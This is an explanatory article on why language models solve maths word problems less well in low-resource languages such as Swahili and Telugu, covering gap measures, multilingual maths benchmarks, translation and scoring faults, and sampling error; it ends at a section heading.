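# Why language models solve maths problems less well in low-resource languages

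## Languages, maths problems and how the gap is defined

A large language model is an AI system that learns from huge amounts of text to predict and produce language, which lets it answer questions, translate and solve maths problems. Models tend to do best on maths problems written in English and other high-resource languages, such as French and Chinese, which have abundant digital text. They do worse in low-resource languages such as Swahili, Telugu or Twi, which have little digital text.

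In one primary-school problem, the Doubtfire sisters adopt 7 kittens from an animal shelter, and then learn that the family's two cats have given birth. Patchy has had three times as many kittens as the sisters adopted, and Trixie has had 12. How many kittens does the family have now? Patchy has 3 × 7 = 21, so the total is 7 + 21 + 12 = 40. The Swahili version ends "Familia ya Doubtfire sasa ina watoto wangapi wa paka?" and contains the same numerals, 7 and 12, with "three times" written as *mara tatu*. Given the Swahili version, gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights, answered 55. *Learning When to Translate for Multilingual Reasoning* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports that the model had tripled Trixie's 12 instead of the adopted 7. The example shows only the Swahili attempt, but *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues,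 2025) gives the model's accuracy on the 125-problem test set that includes this problem as 96.0% in English and 78.7% in Swahili.

This is puzzling because the arithmetic is the same in both languages. A model that can add 7, 21 and 12 after an English question should be able to add them after a Swahili one. In fact, the sum it wrote, 7 + 36 + 12 = 55, is correct.

The model got the story wrong. A maths word problem describes a situation in ordinary language and asks a question that a reader can answer by calculating with the numbers given. The calculation *7 + 3 × 7 + 12* looks the same in a Swahili textbook as in an English one, but a reader has to understand the text about the kittens before writing it down. *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reviews research on schoolchildren, which usually assumes that a pupil builds a picture of the situation from the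 text and then turns that picture into a calculation. Pupils struggle most with these two steps and with picking out the relevant information.

### Training, prompts and reasoning traces

Developers train a language model in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text from a very large corpus, much of it from the web. Pretraining needs only raw text, which researchers call unlabelled data. In fine-tuning, developers train the pretrained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as maths problems with worked solutions. These examples are labelled data because each input comes with the output the model should learn to give. A model's data exposure in a language is the amount of text, or of maths text, in that language that it was trained on. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, before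 the model processes it.

The prompt is the text the user gives the model. It may contain only the problem, or also instructions and a few solved examples. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before the final answer, and this reasoning trace, or chain of thought, can be in a different language from the question. Given the kitten problem in Swahili, gpt-oss-20b produced a trace in English, with bits of Swahili that it was trying to translate. At one point it mistranslated the sisters driving home as a sister who "runs a home for stray cats". Traces are usually in English, even when the question is not. To get traces in the language of the question, Saji, Dabre and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Lingua Franca*, had to add an instruction to the prompt and also supply the opening words of the trace.

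### Which languages count as low-resource

A language's share of the web is the obvious first measure of how much training text it has, because so much pretraining text comes from the web. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) compares each language's share of pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with its share of the world's speakers. English has 42.1% of the pages and 18.5% of the speakers, while Arabic has 0.7% and 4.1%. Japanese and Chinese each have 5.6% of the pages, though Chinese has almost ten times as many speakers.

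Estimates of a language's share of the web depend heavily on what one counts. W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* puts English at 49.5% of websites in August 2026, while OBDILCI, an observatory of linguistic diversity on the internet, estimates that English accounts for about 20% of all web pages. What one counts can even change which of two languages has the larger share. OBDILCI gives Bengali more than twice Thai's share of the whole web, but only a third of Thai's share on a list of popular sites.

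For the smaller languages, absolute amounts are more informative. *Teaching Old Tokenizers New Words* (2025) lists the contents of FineWeb2, a web corpus for pretraining: 1.2 trillion bytes of French, 299 billion of Thai, 93.5 billion of Bengali, 15.5 billion of Telugu and 3.3 billion of Swahili. French has some 360 times as much as Swahili. But byte counts overstate the amount of text in certain scripts, because the standard encoding uses three bytes for a Telugu character and one for most of the letters in Swahili. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper that describes the corpus, gives word counts of 891 million for Telugu and 570 million for Swahili. Telugu therefore has nearly five times as much text as Swahili in bytes, but only about one and a half times as much in words.

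Many studies skip these counts and rely on a ready-made classification. Joshi, Santy and colleagues sorted nearly 2,500 languages into six classes in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (2020). They measured unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages and labelled data by the number of datasets in two large catalogues.

| Class | Nickname | Data available | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
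|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left-Behinds | Virtually none | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | Scraping-Bys | Some unlabelled text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Bhojpuri, Cherokee |
| 2 | Hopefuls | A small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Swahili, Zulu |
| 3 | Rising Stars | Strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Bengali, Indonesian |
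| 4 | Underdogs | Much unlabelled text, less labelled data than class 5 | 18 | 1.6 billion | Korean, Russian |
| 5 | Winners | Abundant data of both kinds | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, French |

As the speaker column shows, a language with little text can still have many speakers. Joshi and colleagues open their paper by comparing two unnamed national languages, one with 29 million native speakers and 2 million Wikipedia articles, the other with 18 million speakers and 5,500 articles. They identify the languages as Dutch and Somali in their conference slides, *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity in the NLP world* (2020). Dutch has 1.6 times as many speakers as Somali but more than 360 times as many articles.

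Massoud and Ahmadi (2026), in *ABAQUS*, checked this on a much larger scale. They scored 8,168 languages from 0 to 100 by their presence in text corpora, models, benchmarks, parallel texts, grammars and dictionaries, and found a rank correlation of only 0.456 between score and number of speakers. Basque and Welsh score far higher than their numbers of speakers would suggest. Malay has roughly 250 million speakers in the database but scores 24, largely because researchers file most of the relevant material under Indonesian.

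The same index only partly supports the Joshi classes. When Massoud and Ahmadi compared languages from different classes, the one in the higher class had the higher score in 96.2% of pairs, but scores vary widely within a class, ranging from 0 to 60 in class 0 alone. The index records whether a language appears in a corpus, not how much of it is there, so it doesn't measure data exposure either. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) objects to the classes' use of Wikipedia size to measure unlabelled text, since it often misrepresents how much exists, and proposes Common Crawl instead.

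The term "low-resource" is even more loosely defined. Massoud and Ahmadi found that researchers had used it or a similar term in paper titles and abstracts for 1,073 languages, some with a few hundred speakers and some with over a billion. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) surveyed 150 papers and identified four different aspects of what makes a language low-resource. Stanford HAI's *Mind the (Language) Gap* (2025) describes languages such as Swahili as both short of data and poorly represented by the data they have. A language can also stop being low-resource, and *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) cites Arabic as an example.

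The same confusion appears in studies of mathematical reasoning. Kang and colleagues, following the Joshi classes, call Thai and Bengali mid-resource. Saji and colleagues call both low-resource, though they note that Bengali is relatively well resourced within that group. Joshi and colleagues put Bengali in class 3 in the paper but in class 4 on the slides.

The size of the gap depends on which languages count as low-resource. In the scores that Kang and colleagues report for gpt-oss-20b on the kitten test set, Swahili and Telugu average 16.1 points below English. Adding Thai and Bengali to the low-resource group reduces the average shortfall to 10.9 points, even though the model and test are the same. Results for single languages are therefore safer to compare across studies than results for groups.

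### Three ways to state the gap

Accuracy is the percentage of problems a model answers correctly. Write $A_{ref}$ for its accuracy in a reference language, usually English, and $A_l$ for its accuracy in the language under study. Then:

$$\text{accuracy gap} = A_{ref} - A_l$$

$$\text{accuracy ratio} = \frac{A_l}{A_{ref}}$$

$$\text{error ratio} = \frac{100 - A_l}{100 - A_{ref}}$$

Kang and colleagues measure the gap in percentage points from the language in which a model scores highest. This is usually English, but it was German for one small model on a science test. They also use the accuracy ratio, averaged over languages.

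Suppose a model solves 98% of problems in English and 90% in Swahili (the figures are invented). The gap is 8 points and the accuracy ratio 0.92, which sounds close to parity. But a pupil who relies on the model gets 2 wrong answers per hundred questions in English and 10 in Swahili, five times as many. The same 8 points mean much less on a hard test:

| Invented case | English | Swahili | Accuracy gap | Accuracy ratio | Error ratio |
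|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model, easy test | 98% | 90% | 8 points | 0.92 | 5.0 |
| Strong model, hard test | 58% | 50% | 8 points | 0.86 | 1.2 |
| Weaker model, easy test | 80% | 60% | 20 points | 0.75 | 2.0 |

The measures can also move in opposite directions over time. If the weaker model in the last row improves until it matches the top row, its gap shrinks from 20 points to 8 while its error ratio rises from 2 to 5. Someone could correctly report this progress as either a narrowing gap or a growing disparity.

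The error ratio is also unstable when English accuracy is near 100%, because it then depends on a handful of English mistakes. On a test of 250 problems, a score of 98% in English means 5 errors. If the model had made 3 instead, the error ratio would rise from 5 to more than 8, while the gap would widen by less than one percentage point.

### Reading, reasoning and answering

None of these measures shows where an error arose. A low score in Swahili could mean that the model cannot read the problem, cannot reason in Swahili, or cannot give its answer in Swahili. People often confuse these causes, which need different tests.

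Kang and colleagues divide the process into understanding the question, reasoning, and generating the final response. In their scheme the model reasons mostly in English, so "reasoning" means carrying out the steps after a shift into English. Testing whether the same model could carry them out in Swahili requires traces in Swahili, which is why Saji and colleagues intervened in the trace.

*Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026), which trains a model to explain its solutions to Swahili-speaking students, scores the final number separately from the Swahili of the explanation. A model that reaches the right number by reasoning in English gets credit for the number but fails on the Swahili. Tests that check only the number measure almost nothing about the quality of a Swahili answer, since 40 is written "40" in both English and Swahili.

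The kitten error is an understanding failure, an error caused by misreading the question. An execution failure is a mistake in carrying out the steps, even though the question was available in a language the model reads well. For example, gpt-oss-20b would have made an execution failure if it had correctly tripled the 7 and then added wrongly.

Researchers have proposed several causes for the gap. Models are trained on little text in low-resource languages, and perhaps on even less mathematics in them. They may misread the question, or reason less well when they have to write their reasoning in the language. Tokenizers may split some languages into many small pieces, and the model's internal representations of the same problem in two languages may not match. Part of the measured gap may also come from the tests, through bad translations or scoring programs that miss correct answers. Some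 of these explanations are compatible. Scarce training data, for instance, could cause the misreading, in which case researchers could correctly attribute the gap to either one.

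## How cross-lingual maths benchmarks are built

The kitten problem comes from GSM8K, a collection of English primary-school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. A professional translator later translated the problem into Swahili. Most tests of the gap use a parallel benchmark, which contains the same problems in several languages. Researchers build one by translating English problems with known answers, then compare a model's scores across the languages. Later tests have used different problems, languages and translators, and these choices affect what one can conclude from a score.

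### MGSM

*Language Models are Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoners* (Shi, Suzgun and colleagues, 2022) introduced the Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM), which uses the first 250 problems in GSM8K's official test set. Each problem takes two to eight steps in the official solutions.

The Multilingual Grade School Math benchmark (MGSM) covers ten languages besides English: Bengali, Chinese, French, German, Japanese, Russian, Spanish, Swahili, Telugu and Thai. The languages differ widely in how much web text they have, and they also differ in grammar and script. Swahili is the only African language among them.

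Paid professionals translated the problems. All were native speakers of the target language with at least two years' experience, and all signed a declaration that they would not use machine translation. The translation agency compared their wording with the output of popular machine translation services and had another translator check a random subset. The ban mattered because one experiment used Google Translate to turn the problems back into English, which might be unusually easy if Google Translate had produced the translations.

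MGSM had five translators for Thai, three for Russian, two each for Chinese and German, and one for every other language. One person's habits and mistakes therefore run through all 250 Swahili problems. Checking a random subset catches only some of the mistakes, and researchers have since published a corrected version of MGSM.

Shi and colleagues kept Arabic numerals (0 to 9) in every language so that they could score all answers the same way. But Bengali, Telugu and Thai also have their own digits. A model can therefore get full marks on the Bengali version even if it cannot recognise ৭ as 7.

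### Four ways to put the question

The same paper set out four ways of giving a model a problem in another language. In its German example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 more cans of 3 balls each, and the model has to work out how many he has now.

- Direct answer: the model reads the German question and writes only "Antwort: 11".
- Native-language steps: the model reads the German question and reasons in German, starting with "Roger begann mit 5 Bällen" and ending with 5 + 6 = 11.
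- English steps: the model reads the German question but reasons in English, starting with "Roger started with 5 balls".
- Translate first: Google Translate turns the question into English, and the model reads and solves the English version.

Comparing these set-ups helps show where a model goes wrong. If it does better with English steps than with native-language steps, it probably has trouble reasoning in the language, since the question is the same in both cases. If it does better still when Google Translate first puts the question into English, it probably has trouble reading the language, since it reasons in English either way. Both comparisons are imperfect. For example, Google Translate makes mistakes, so translating first does not show how the model would do with a perfect English version.

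The solved examples in the prompt also affect scores. Shi and colleagues usually gave six, but GPT-3, one of the two models they tested, got fewer in some languages because six would have exceeded its token limit. They also tried using English examples for every language, which cut the accuracy of Google's PaLM on Swahili problems with reasoning steps in English from 44.4% to 24.8%. Two studies can therefore report very different results for the same model on the same 250 problems.

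### Easier problems and more African languages

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) built MSVAMP for *Breaking Language Barriers in Multilingual Mathematical Reasoning* to test whether their models could solve kinds of problem they had not been trained on. They had fine-tuned the models on translations of GSM8K's training problems, and MGSM also comes from GSM8K, so it could not test this. They took 1,000 problems from SVAMP, an English set of simple word problems, and used Google Translate to translate the questions into nine languages, all of MGSM's except Telugu.

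MSVAMP has four times as many problems as MGSM. Native speakers checked 500 of its problems in each language and agreed that the meaning matched the original in 92.4% to 96.9% of cases, depending on the language. For Swahili, the figure was 93.4%.

MSVAMP is generally easier than MGSM, though not equally so in every language. GPT-4 scored about 80% in English on both tests. In Swahili it scored 64.4% on MGSM and 75.7% on MSVAMP, so its accuracy gap was 15.6 points on one test and 4.4 on the other. ChatGPT did better on MSVAMP in both languages, by 14 points in English and 28 in Swahili. (Both models got two solved examples in English. As printed in the paper, one of them works out 16 − 10 = 6 and then gives the answer as 7.)

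Researchers still use the two tests together. *Align to the Pivot* (2026) trains a model on translated GSM8K problems, then tests it on familiar material with MGSM and on less familiar material with MSVAMP.

Neither test has any African language except Swahili. Adelani and colleagues addressed this in *IrokoBench* (2024), a set of tests for African languages. For its maths test, AfriMGSM, human translators put MGSM's 250 problems into 17 languages: Amharic, Ewe, Hausa, Igbo, Kinyarwanda, Lingala, Luganda, Oromo, Sesotho, Shona, Swahili, Twi, Vai, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Because the problems are the same, researchers can compare a model's score in Twi with its score in Thai.

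### Competition problems

By 2025 MGSM was becoming too easy. *Linguistic Generalizability of Test-Time Scaling in Mathematical Reasoning* (Son, Hong et al., 2025) lists the MGSM scores of six models, five of them between 82% and 90%. Because this left so few failures to compare, the paper introduces a harder test, MCLM (Multilingual Competition Level Math), built from four sources.

Two of the sources are in English: 100 problems from MATH-500, a standard set of competition problems, and all 30 from the 2024 AIME, an American contest for strong secondary-school pupils. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, translated these, giving 55 languages in all. The researchers checked that the translations preserved the equations and answers, but this check would miss a mistranslated word in the surrounding text.

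MCLM also includes 27 problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which has official translations. Son and colleagues collected these in 38 languages and left a blank wherever they found no official version. They also gathered about 30 problems per language from national and regional olympiads in 11 languages. These problems are not translations of one another, so the German problems differ from the Polish ones.

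None of the olympiad material is in Swahili, Bengali or Telugu. MCLM's problems in these languages are all GPT-4o translations, so the checks are weakest for the languages that are likely to be hardest to translate into.

Luo and colleagues' *MMATH* (2025) also moves beyond school word problems, with 374 harder problems in ten languages.

### PolyMath and its weighted score

*PolyMath* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines easy and hard problems in one test. It has 500 problems in 18 languages, 125 at each of four levels. The low level comes from MGSM. The medium level has university exercises, entrance exams and easier competitions, and the high level has harder competitions such as the AIME. The top level has 100 problems from leading olympiads and 25 from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Human experts assigned the levels.

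GPT-4o drafted the new translations. Mathematicians listed the terms that had to be translated correctly, and language experts then corrected the drafts at about eight problems an hour. Among the high-level problems, they found content errors in 20.0% of the Swahili drafts and 1.6% of the French ones. GPT-4o also translated MCLM's AIME problems, but without this kind of correction. If a model scores badly on them in Swahili, translation errors may be part of the reason.

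The levels also differ in how much language they contain. Wang and colleagues measured what share of each problem remains after removing the formulas, and found 97.4% at the low level, 43.5% at the medium level and about 55% at the two highest. A model therefore has less text to misread in a hard problem, so a small gap on olympiad problems is weak evidence that it reads the language well.

To combine the levels into one number, PolyMath uses a difficulty-weighted accuracy, in which each level counts twice as much as the one below. If $a_1$ to $a_4$ are the accuracies from the low level to the top, then:

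$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{1a_1 + 2a_2 + 4a_3 + 8a_4}{15}$$

Dividing by 15, the sum of the weights, keeps the score between 0 and 100. OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o-latest, averaged over the 18 languages, scored 91.6%, 40.8%, 20.4% and 13.7% on the four levels:

$$\frac{91.6 + 2(40.8) + 4(20.4) + 8(13.7)}{15} = \frac{364.4}{15} \approx 24.3$$

Its plain average is 41.6. The weighted score is much lower because the top level, where the model got about one problem in seven right, accounts for more than half of the weight.

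Weighting harder problems more heavily makes sense for ranking strong models, but it can hide a language gap. If a model scores 15 points lower in Swahili than in English on the word problems and equally well on everything else, its weighted score falls by only one point. Separate scores for the four levels show the gap more clearly.

### Problems from Bangladeshi schools

For *BanglaMATH*, Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025) collected 1,703 problems for grades 6 to 8 from exercise books, quizzes and exams written in Bangla (also called Bengali). They converted the files to text, typed out what the software could not handle, and removed duplicates and any problem that needed a picture. They also labelled each problem with its grade, the number of steps it takes and the length of its longest number.

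In one problem, a doctor tells a patient to take a tablet every half hour from 6 a.m. to noon, and the pupil has to work out how many tablets the patient needs. Prices are in taka, and many of the numbers are in Bangla digits. MGSM's translated problems keep their American setting. In one of the German problems, Toula buys doughnuts, mini-cupcakes and mini-cheesecakes at a bakery, all priced in US dollars per dozen.

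Local problems can also have faults. One sample problem from BanglaMATH compares selling an article at a 20% profit with selling it "at 20%", and the official answer of 150 taka is right only if the second sale is at a loss. Another asks only for a definition of notation. Nearly one question in ten needs an answer in words, which is harder to score than a number.

The prompts also differ. For BanglaMATH, Prama and colleagues told the models to give only the answer, as in the direct-answer set-up. Studies using MGSM usually let models write out their steps, so a model's BanglaMATH score is not comparable with its Bengali score on MGSM.

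| Test | Year | Languages, with English | Items per language | Level | Method of translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGSM | 2022 | 11 | 250 | Primary school | Professional translators |
| MSVAMP | 2023 | 10 | 1,000 | Primary school, generally easier | Google Translate; native speakers checked half |
| AfriMGSM | 2024 | 17 African languages and English | 250 | Primary school | Human translators |
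| MCLM: MATH-500 and AIME | 2025 | 55 | 130 | Competition | GPT-4o |
| MCLM: International Olympiad | 2025 | 38 | 22–27 | Olympiad | Official translations |
| MCLM: other olympiads | 2025 | 11 | 28–31 | Olympiad | None; different problems in each language |
| PolyMath | 2025 | 18 | 500 | Primary school to research | MGSM and other existing versions at the low level; otherwise GPT-4o drafts that experts corrected |
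| BanglaMATH | 2025 | Bangla only | 1,703 | Grades 6–8 | None |

The number of problems limits how small a gap a test can detect. One answer is worth 0.4 points on a test of 250 problems and 3.3 points on the 30 AIME problems. If the problems were a random sample, a score of 80% would have a 95% margin of error of about 5 points on 250 problems, 7 on 125 and 14 on 30. Son and colleagues compared their 100 MATH problems with the full set of 500, using ten models and 14 languages. The models' average scores on the two sets differed by 0.5 to 4.2 points.

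### Matched problems and local problems

A parallel benchmark has the same problems in each language, so researchers can compare a model's results problem by problem as well as its overall accuracy. In an invented example, a model solves 195 of 250 problems in both English and Swahili, 30 only in English, 10 only in Swahili and 15 in neither. Its accuracy is 90% in English and 82% in Swahili. Researchers can read the 30 problems it solved only in English to look for what went wrong in Swahili.

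They can also measure how consistent the model is. Son and colleagues use a statistic called Fleiss' kappa, which normally measures how far several human judges agree. Here each language plays the part of a judge, and its verdict on a problem is whether the model solved it:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

$P$ is the observed rate of agreement between languages, and $P_e$ is the rate expected by chance. In the invented case, the model is right in both languages on 195 problems and wrong in both on 15, so the results agree on 210 problems and $P$ = 0.84. The model is right 86% of the time across both languages, so $P_e$ = 0.86² + 0.14² ≈ 0.76. Kappa is then about 0.34, on a scale where 1 means that the model solves exactly the same problems in both languages and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The model's results differ between the languages on 40 problems, which a reader could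 not work out from the 8-point gap alone.

Even when the problems match across languages, a model's training data may include some of the English versions, because GSM8K has been public in English since 2021. Son and colleagues noticed that a small Llama model could give correct answers to some competition problems without any visible reasoning, which suggests that those problems were in its training data. If a model has memorised a problem in English but was never trained on the Swahili version, the resulting difference in scores on a parallel benchmark is included in the measured language gap.

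When a benchmark uses different problems in each language, an accuracy gap may only mean that one country sets harder questions. In MCLM, the scores of o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, have a standard deviation across languages of 5.4 points on the translated AIME problems. On the national and regional olympiad problems it is 16.9 points, even though these cover only 11 languages, most of them well resourced, such as German, Japanese and Russian. Uneven difficulty probably explains much of the difference. The number of problems does not explain it, because both sets have about 30 per language.

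For the same reason, the full BanglaMATH test cannot show whether a model would have done better in English. Prama and colleagues therefore translated 60 of the problems into English. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 each scored about 6.5 percentage points higher on the English versions, a difference of about four problems.

This experiment is a small parallel benchmark whose problems were translated from Bangla into English. MGSM's problems were translated from English, so a bad translation makes the Swahili version harder and tends to widen the gap. Here, a bad translation makes the English version harder and tends to narrow it. Finding a gap with both directions of translation is therefore better evidence of a real difference than finding it with only one.

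*GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) describes a larger benchmark, MathMist, which has 2,890 matched problems in Bangla and English from secondary-school textbooks. OpenAI's GPT-OSS scored 88.97% in Bangla and 90.20% in English, a gap of only 1.2 points. MathMist covers 13 languages in all, but language models produced the text for those other than Bangla and English.

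## How translation errors and scoring rules distort the measured gap

On the original MGSM, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English, 95.2% in Swahili and 80.0% in French. A shortage of training text can't explain the low French score, since the web has far more French than Swahili. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) tested eleven models, and French was the worst language for five of them. They suspected the test was at fault, and found mistranslated questions and a scoring program that marked some correct answers wrong.

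They used an ordinary set-up, giving each question to each model once, with prompts and scoring code that are publicly available on Kaggle, a data-science website. The prompt was in the question's language and asked for reasoning steps, then a whole number on the last line after that language's word for "Answer".

### Mistranslated questions

In one English problem, a glass costs $5, but "every second glass" costs 60% of that. The German version says "jedes weitere Glas", which means "each additional glass". Sixteen glasses would cost 8 × 5 + 8 × 3 = $64 in English and 5 + 15 × 3 = $50 in German, so a model that read the German correctly would be marked wrong.

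Another German question omitted the word "not", so it asked how many girls were in the Girl Scouts instead of how many were not. "Round to the nearest dollar" became "round up", and "5 less" became "5 times less". One translator wrote "Thursday" instead of "Tuesday", but most models still gave the intended answer.

A few of the English originals were also faulty. In one, Adrien earns 30% more than Lylah, which makes the answer about 99,077. The official answer of 95,200 would be right only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. Others have two reasonable answers. For example, someone who is now 34 and has taken holidays every year since the age of 23 could have had 11 or 12 years of them. Peter and colleagues changed 22 of the 250 English problems.

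To find bad translations, the researchers looked for questions that most of the strong models got wrong. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro translated these again and checked that the new versions kept all the relevant facts. The researchers then tested the models on the new versions. If the models still failed, the researchers repeated the process or, if the English was ambiguous, reworded it. They published the result as MGSM-Rev2.

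### Correct answers marked wrong

Scoring programs use a rule, called answer extraction, to find the final number in a model's output. The Kaggle program looks for the answer word, such as "Réponse" in French, deletes any commas after it and takes the last number, treating a full stop as a decimal point. This works for English, where 2,000 becomes 2000. But a model answering in French may write two thousand as 2.000, which the program records as 2, or a price of 18 dollars as 18,00, which it records as 1800.

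Peter and colleagues' replacement rule takes the last number anywhere in the response, drops a final ",00" or ".00", and deletes the remaining commas, full stops and spaces. This works only because every MGSM answer is a whole number. On a test with decimal answers, it would turn 2.5 into 25.

Gemma 3 27B, a Google model with downloadable weights, often wrote its Bengali answers in Bengali digits, so a correct ১৮ did not match the official 18. It scored 45.2% in Bengali. Peter and colleagues found frequent use of native digits only in Bengali, and fixed the problem by converting them to Arabic digits.

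They also scored the models with each repair on its own, which shows how much each one contributed:

| Model and language | Original test | New extraction only | New questions only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, French | 80.0% | 90.0% | 88.0% | 98.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B, Bengali | 45.2% | 86.4% | 44.0% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Bengali | 90.4% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5, Swahili | 95.2% | 95.2% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
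| gpt-oss-20b, Swahili | 75.6% | 76.8% | 79.6% | 81.2% |

For GPT-5 in French, the two repairs mattered about equally. Gemma's low Bengali score was almost entirely due to a scoring error. Gemini 2.5 Pro's Bengali score rose by 1.2 points with each repair alone and by 8.4 points with both. The combined gain may be larger because the new Bengali questions led the model to use Bengali digits more often, which would have hidden the benefit until the scoring program could read those digits. Peter and colleagues do not discuss this.

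Scoring a response by its last number also causes errors. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, ran 20 models on the repaired test and found that the last number was sometimes not the model's answer. If a model wrote "She earns $18 a day by selling 9 eggs", the program would record 9 instead of 18. They therefore had three language models judge each response and took the majority verdict.

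The prompt can matter more than the scoring. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 98.5% across the ten other languages in Peter and colleagues' test but only 54.0% in Bajpai and colleagues', probably because the first prompt asked for reasoning steps and the second asked only for an answer. The model did equally badly in English in the second test, so its accuracy gap stayed close to zero. But someone who compared its English score from the first study with its Swahili score from the second would wrongly find a large gap between the languages.

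### The gaps that remain

After both repairs, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English and 98.4% in French. The difference between its best and worst languages was 1.6 points, compared with 1.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the three models scored highest in English.

Smaller models also improved in French, but several still did much worse in Swahili than in English. The table shows the accuracy gap in percentage points, calculated from Peter and colleagues' scores:

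| Model | French, before | French, after | Swahili, before | Swahili, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 17.6 | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.4 | −0.4 | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 7.6 | 1.2 | 10.8 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11.6 | 2.0 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15.2 | 4.0 | 13.2 | 12.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 13.2 | 2.0 | 22.0 | 18.4 |

The faults in the test made French look harder for the models than it was and hid how much Swahili differed from it. With those faults corrected, gpt-oss-20b still scored 81.2% in Swahili against 99.6% in English, a gap just 3.6 points smaller than before. Faulty questions and scoring explain most of the French gap for every model in the table, but only a small part of the Swahili gap for the weakest ones.

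An average over languages can hide this. Bajpai and colleagues give an average gap of 3.8 points for gpt-oss-20b on the repaired test. The average gap in Peter and colleagues' scores is almost the same, and nearly half of it comes from Swahili alone.

### Did the repair make the test too easy?

Peter and colleagues retranslated or reworded questions until strong models could solve them, which is a risky way to repair a test of those same models. Suppose a Swahili question is correct and natural but uses an idiom that most models misread. The procedure would flag it as a probable translation error and replace it with wording that Gemini had chosen and other models could follow. That would remove the difficulty the test is supposed to measure. Strong models' near-perfect scores are partly a result of this procedure, so they are weak evidence that those models read Swahili as well as English.

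Some evidence suggests that this happened. Peter and colleagues had another Gemini model classify the changes. The most common type made the wording clearer or more precise, followed by corrections of wrong numbers and facts. Some of these clarifications fixed real ambiguities in the English, but clearer wording also makes a question easier to read.

On the other hand, the German mistakes are clear, and no model should get credit for answering a different question. Even with the original questions, the new extraction rule cuts GPT-5's French gap from 17.6 points to 7.6, so scoring alone accounted for 10 points of it. The procedure also didn't make everything easy, since gpt-oss-20b still fails almost one in five Swahili problems.

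A better check would have bilingual readers compare all 250 questions with the English without knowing which ones the models had failed. Peter and colleagues say that checking by hand would probably give the best quality but is slow and expensive. Until someone does it, the original and repaired scores are best treated as a range. For GPT-5 in Swahili, the range is narrow, with a gap of 2.4 points on the original test and 1.2 on the repaired one.

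### Sampling error

The 1.2 points between GPT-5's repaired English and French scores amount to three questions out of 250. A different set of 250 problems might easily have reversed the order. If the problems are a random sample of those a researcher cares about, the standard error of an accuracy $p$ (written as a fraction) on $n$ problems is:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

An approximate 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. For 95% accuracy on 250 problems, as in MGSM:

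$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{250}} \approx 0.027$$

The interval is therefore about 92.3% to 97.7%. For 50% accuracy on 125 problems, the size of one PolyMath level, the margin is 8.8 points and the interval is 41.2% to 58.8%. The formula is unreliable near 100%, where it can give impossible values. The Wilson interval avoids this problem and gives 97.8% to 99.9% for GPT-5's 249 correct answers in English. GPT-5's French score of 98.4% falls inside that range.

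Comparing two such intervals wastes information when the problems match across languages. Some problems are hard in any language, and this affects both scores. A paired comparison removes that shared difficulty by taking the difference between the two results on each problem. If $E$ is 1 when the model solves a problem in English and 0 when it doesn't, and $S$ is the same for Swahili, then:

$$\text{Var}(E - S) = \text{Var}(E) + \text{Var}(S) - 2\,\text{Cov}(E, S)$$

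The covariance is positive when the model tends to succeed or fail on the same problems in both languages, and subtracting it lowers the standard error of the difference. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls this a "free" reduction in error when comparing two models on the same questions, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends it. The same mathematics applies when comparing one model's scores in two languages.

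In the earlier invented example, the model solved 30 of the 250 problems only in English and 10 only in Swahili, a gap of 8 points. Treating the two scores as independent gives a 95% interval of 2.0 to 14.0 points, while the paired calculation narrows it to 3.1 to 12.9 without testing more problems.

GPT-5 missed one problem in English and four in French, and even comparing the results problem by problem can't show that it does better in English. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if the problem it missed in English was also one of the four it missed in French. The results would then differ on three problems, all in favour of English. If each were equally likely to favour either language, all three would favour the same one a quarter of the time. The Swahili gap for gpt-oss-20b is 46 problems, far too many to blame on chance.

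Averaging over languages adds less precision than one might expect, because the same problems are repeated in each language. Ten translations of 250 problems give 2,500 answers to only 250 distinct problems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* lists MGSM among the tests whose questions come in related groups, and recommends a standard error that accounts for these groups. Models also add noise, since they can answer the same question differently on different attempts. Peter and colleagues asked each question once, while Bajpai and colleagues asked each one ten times.

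### Limits on output length

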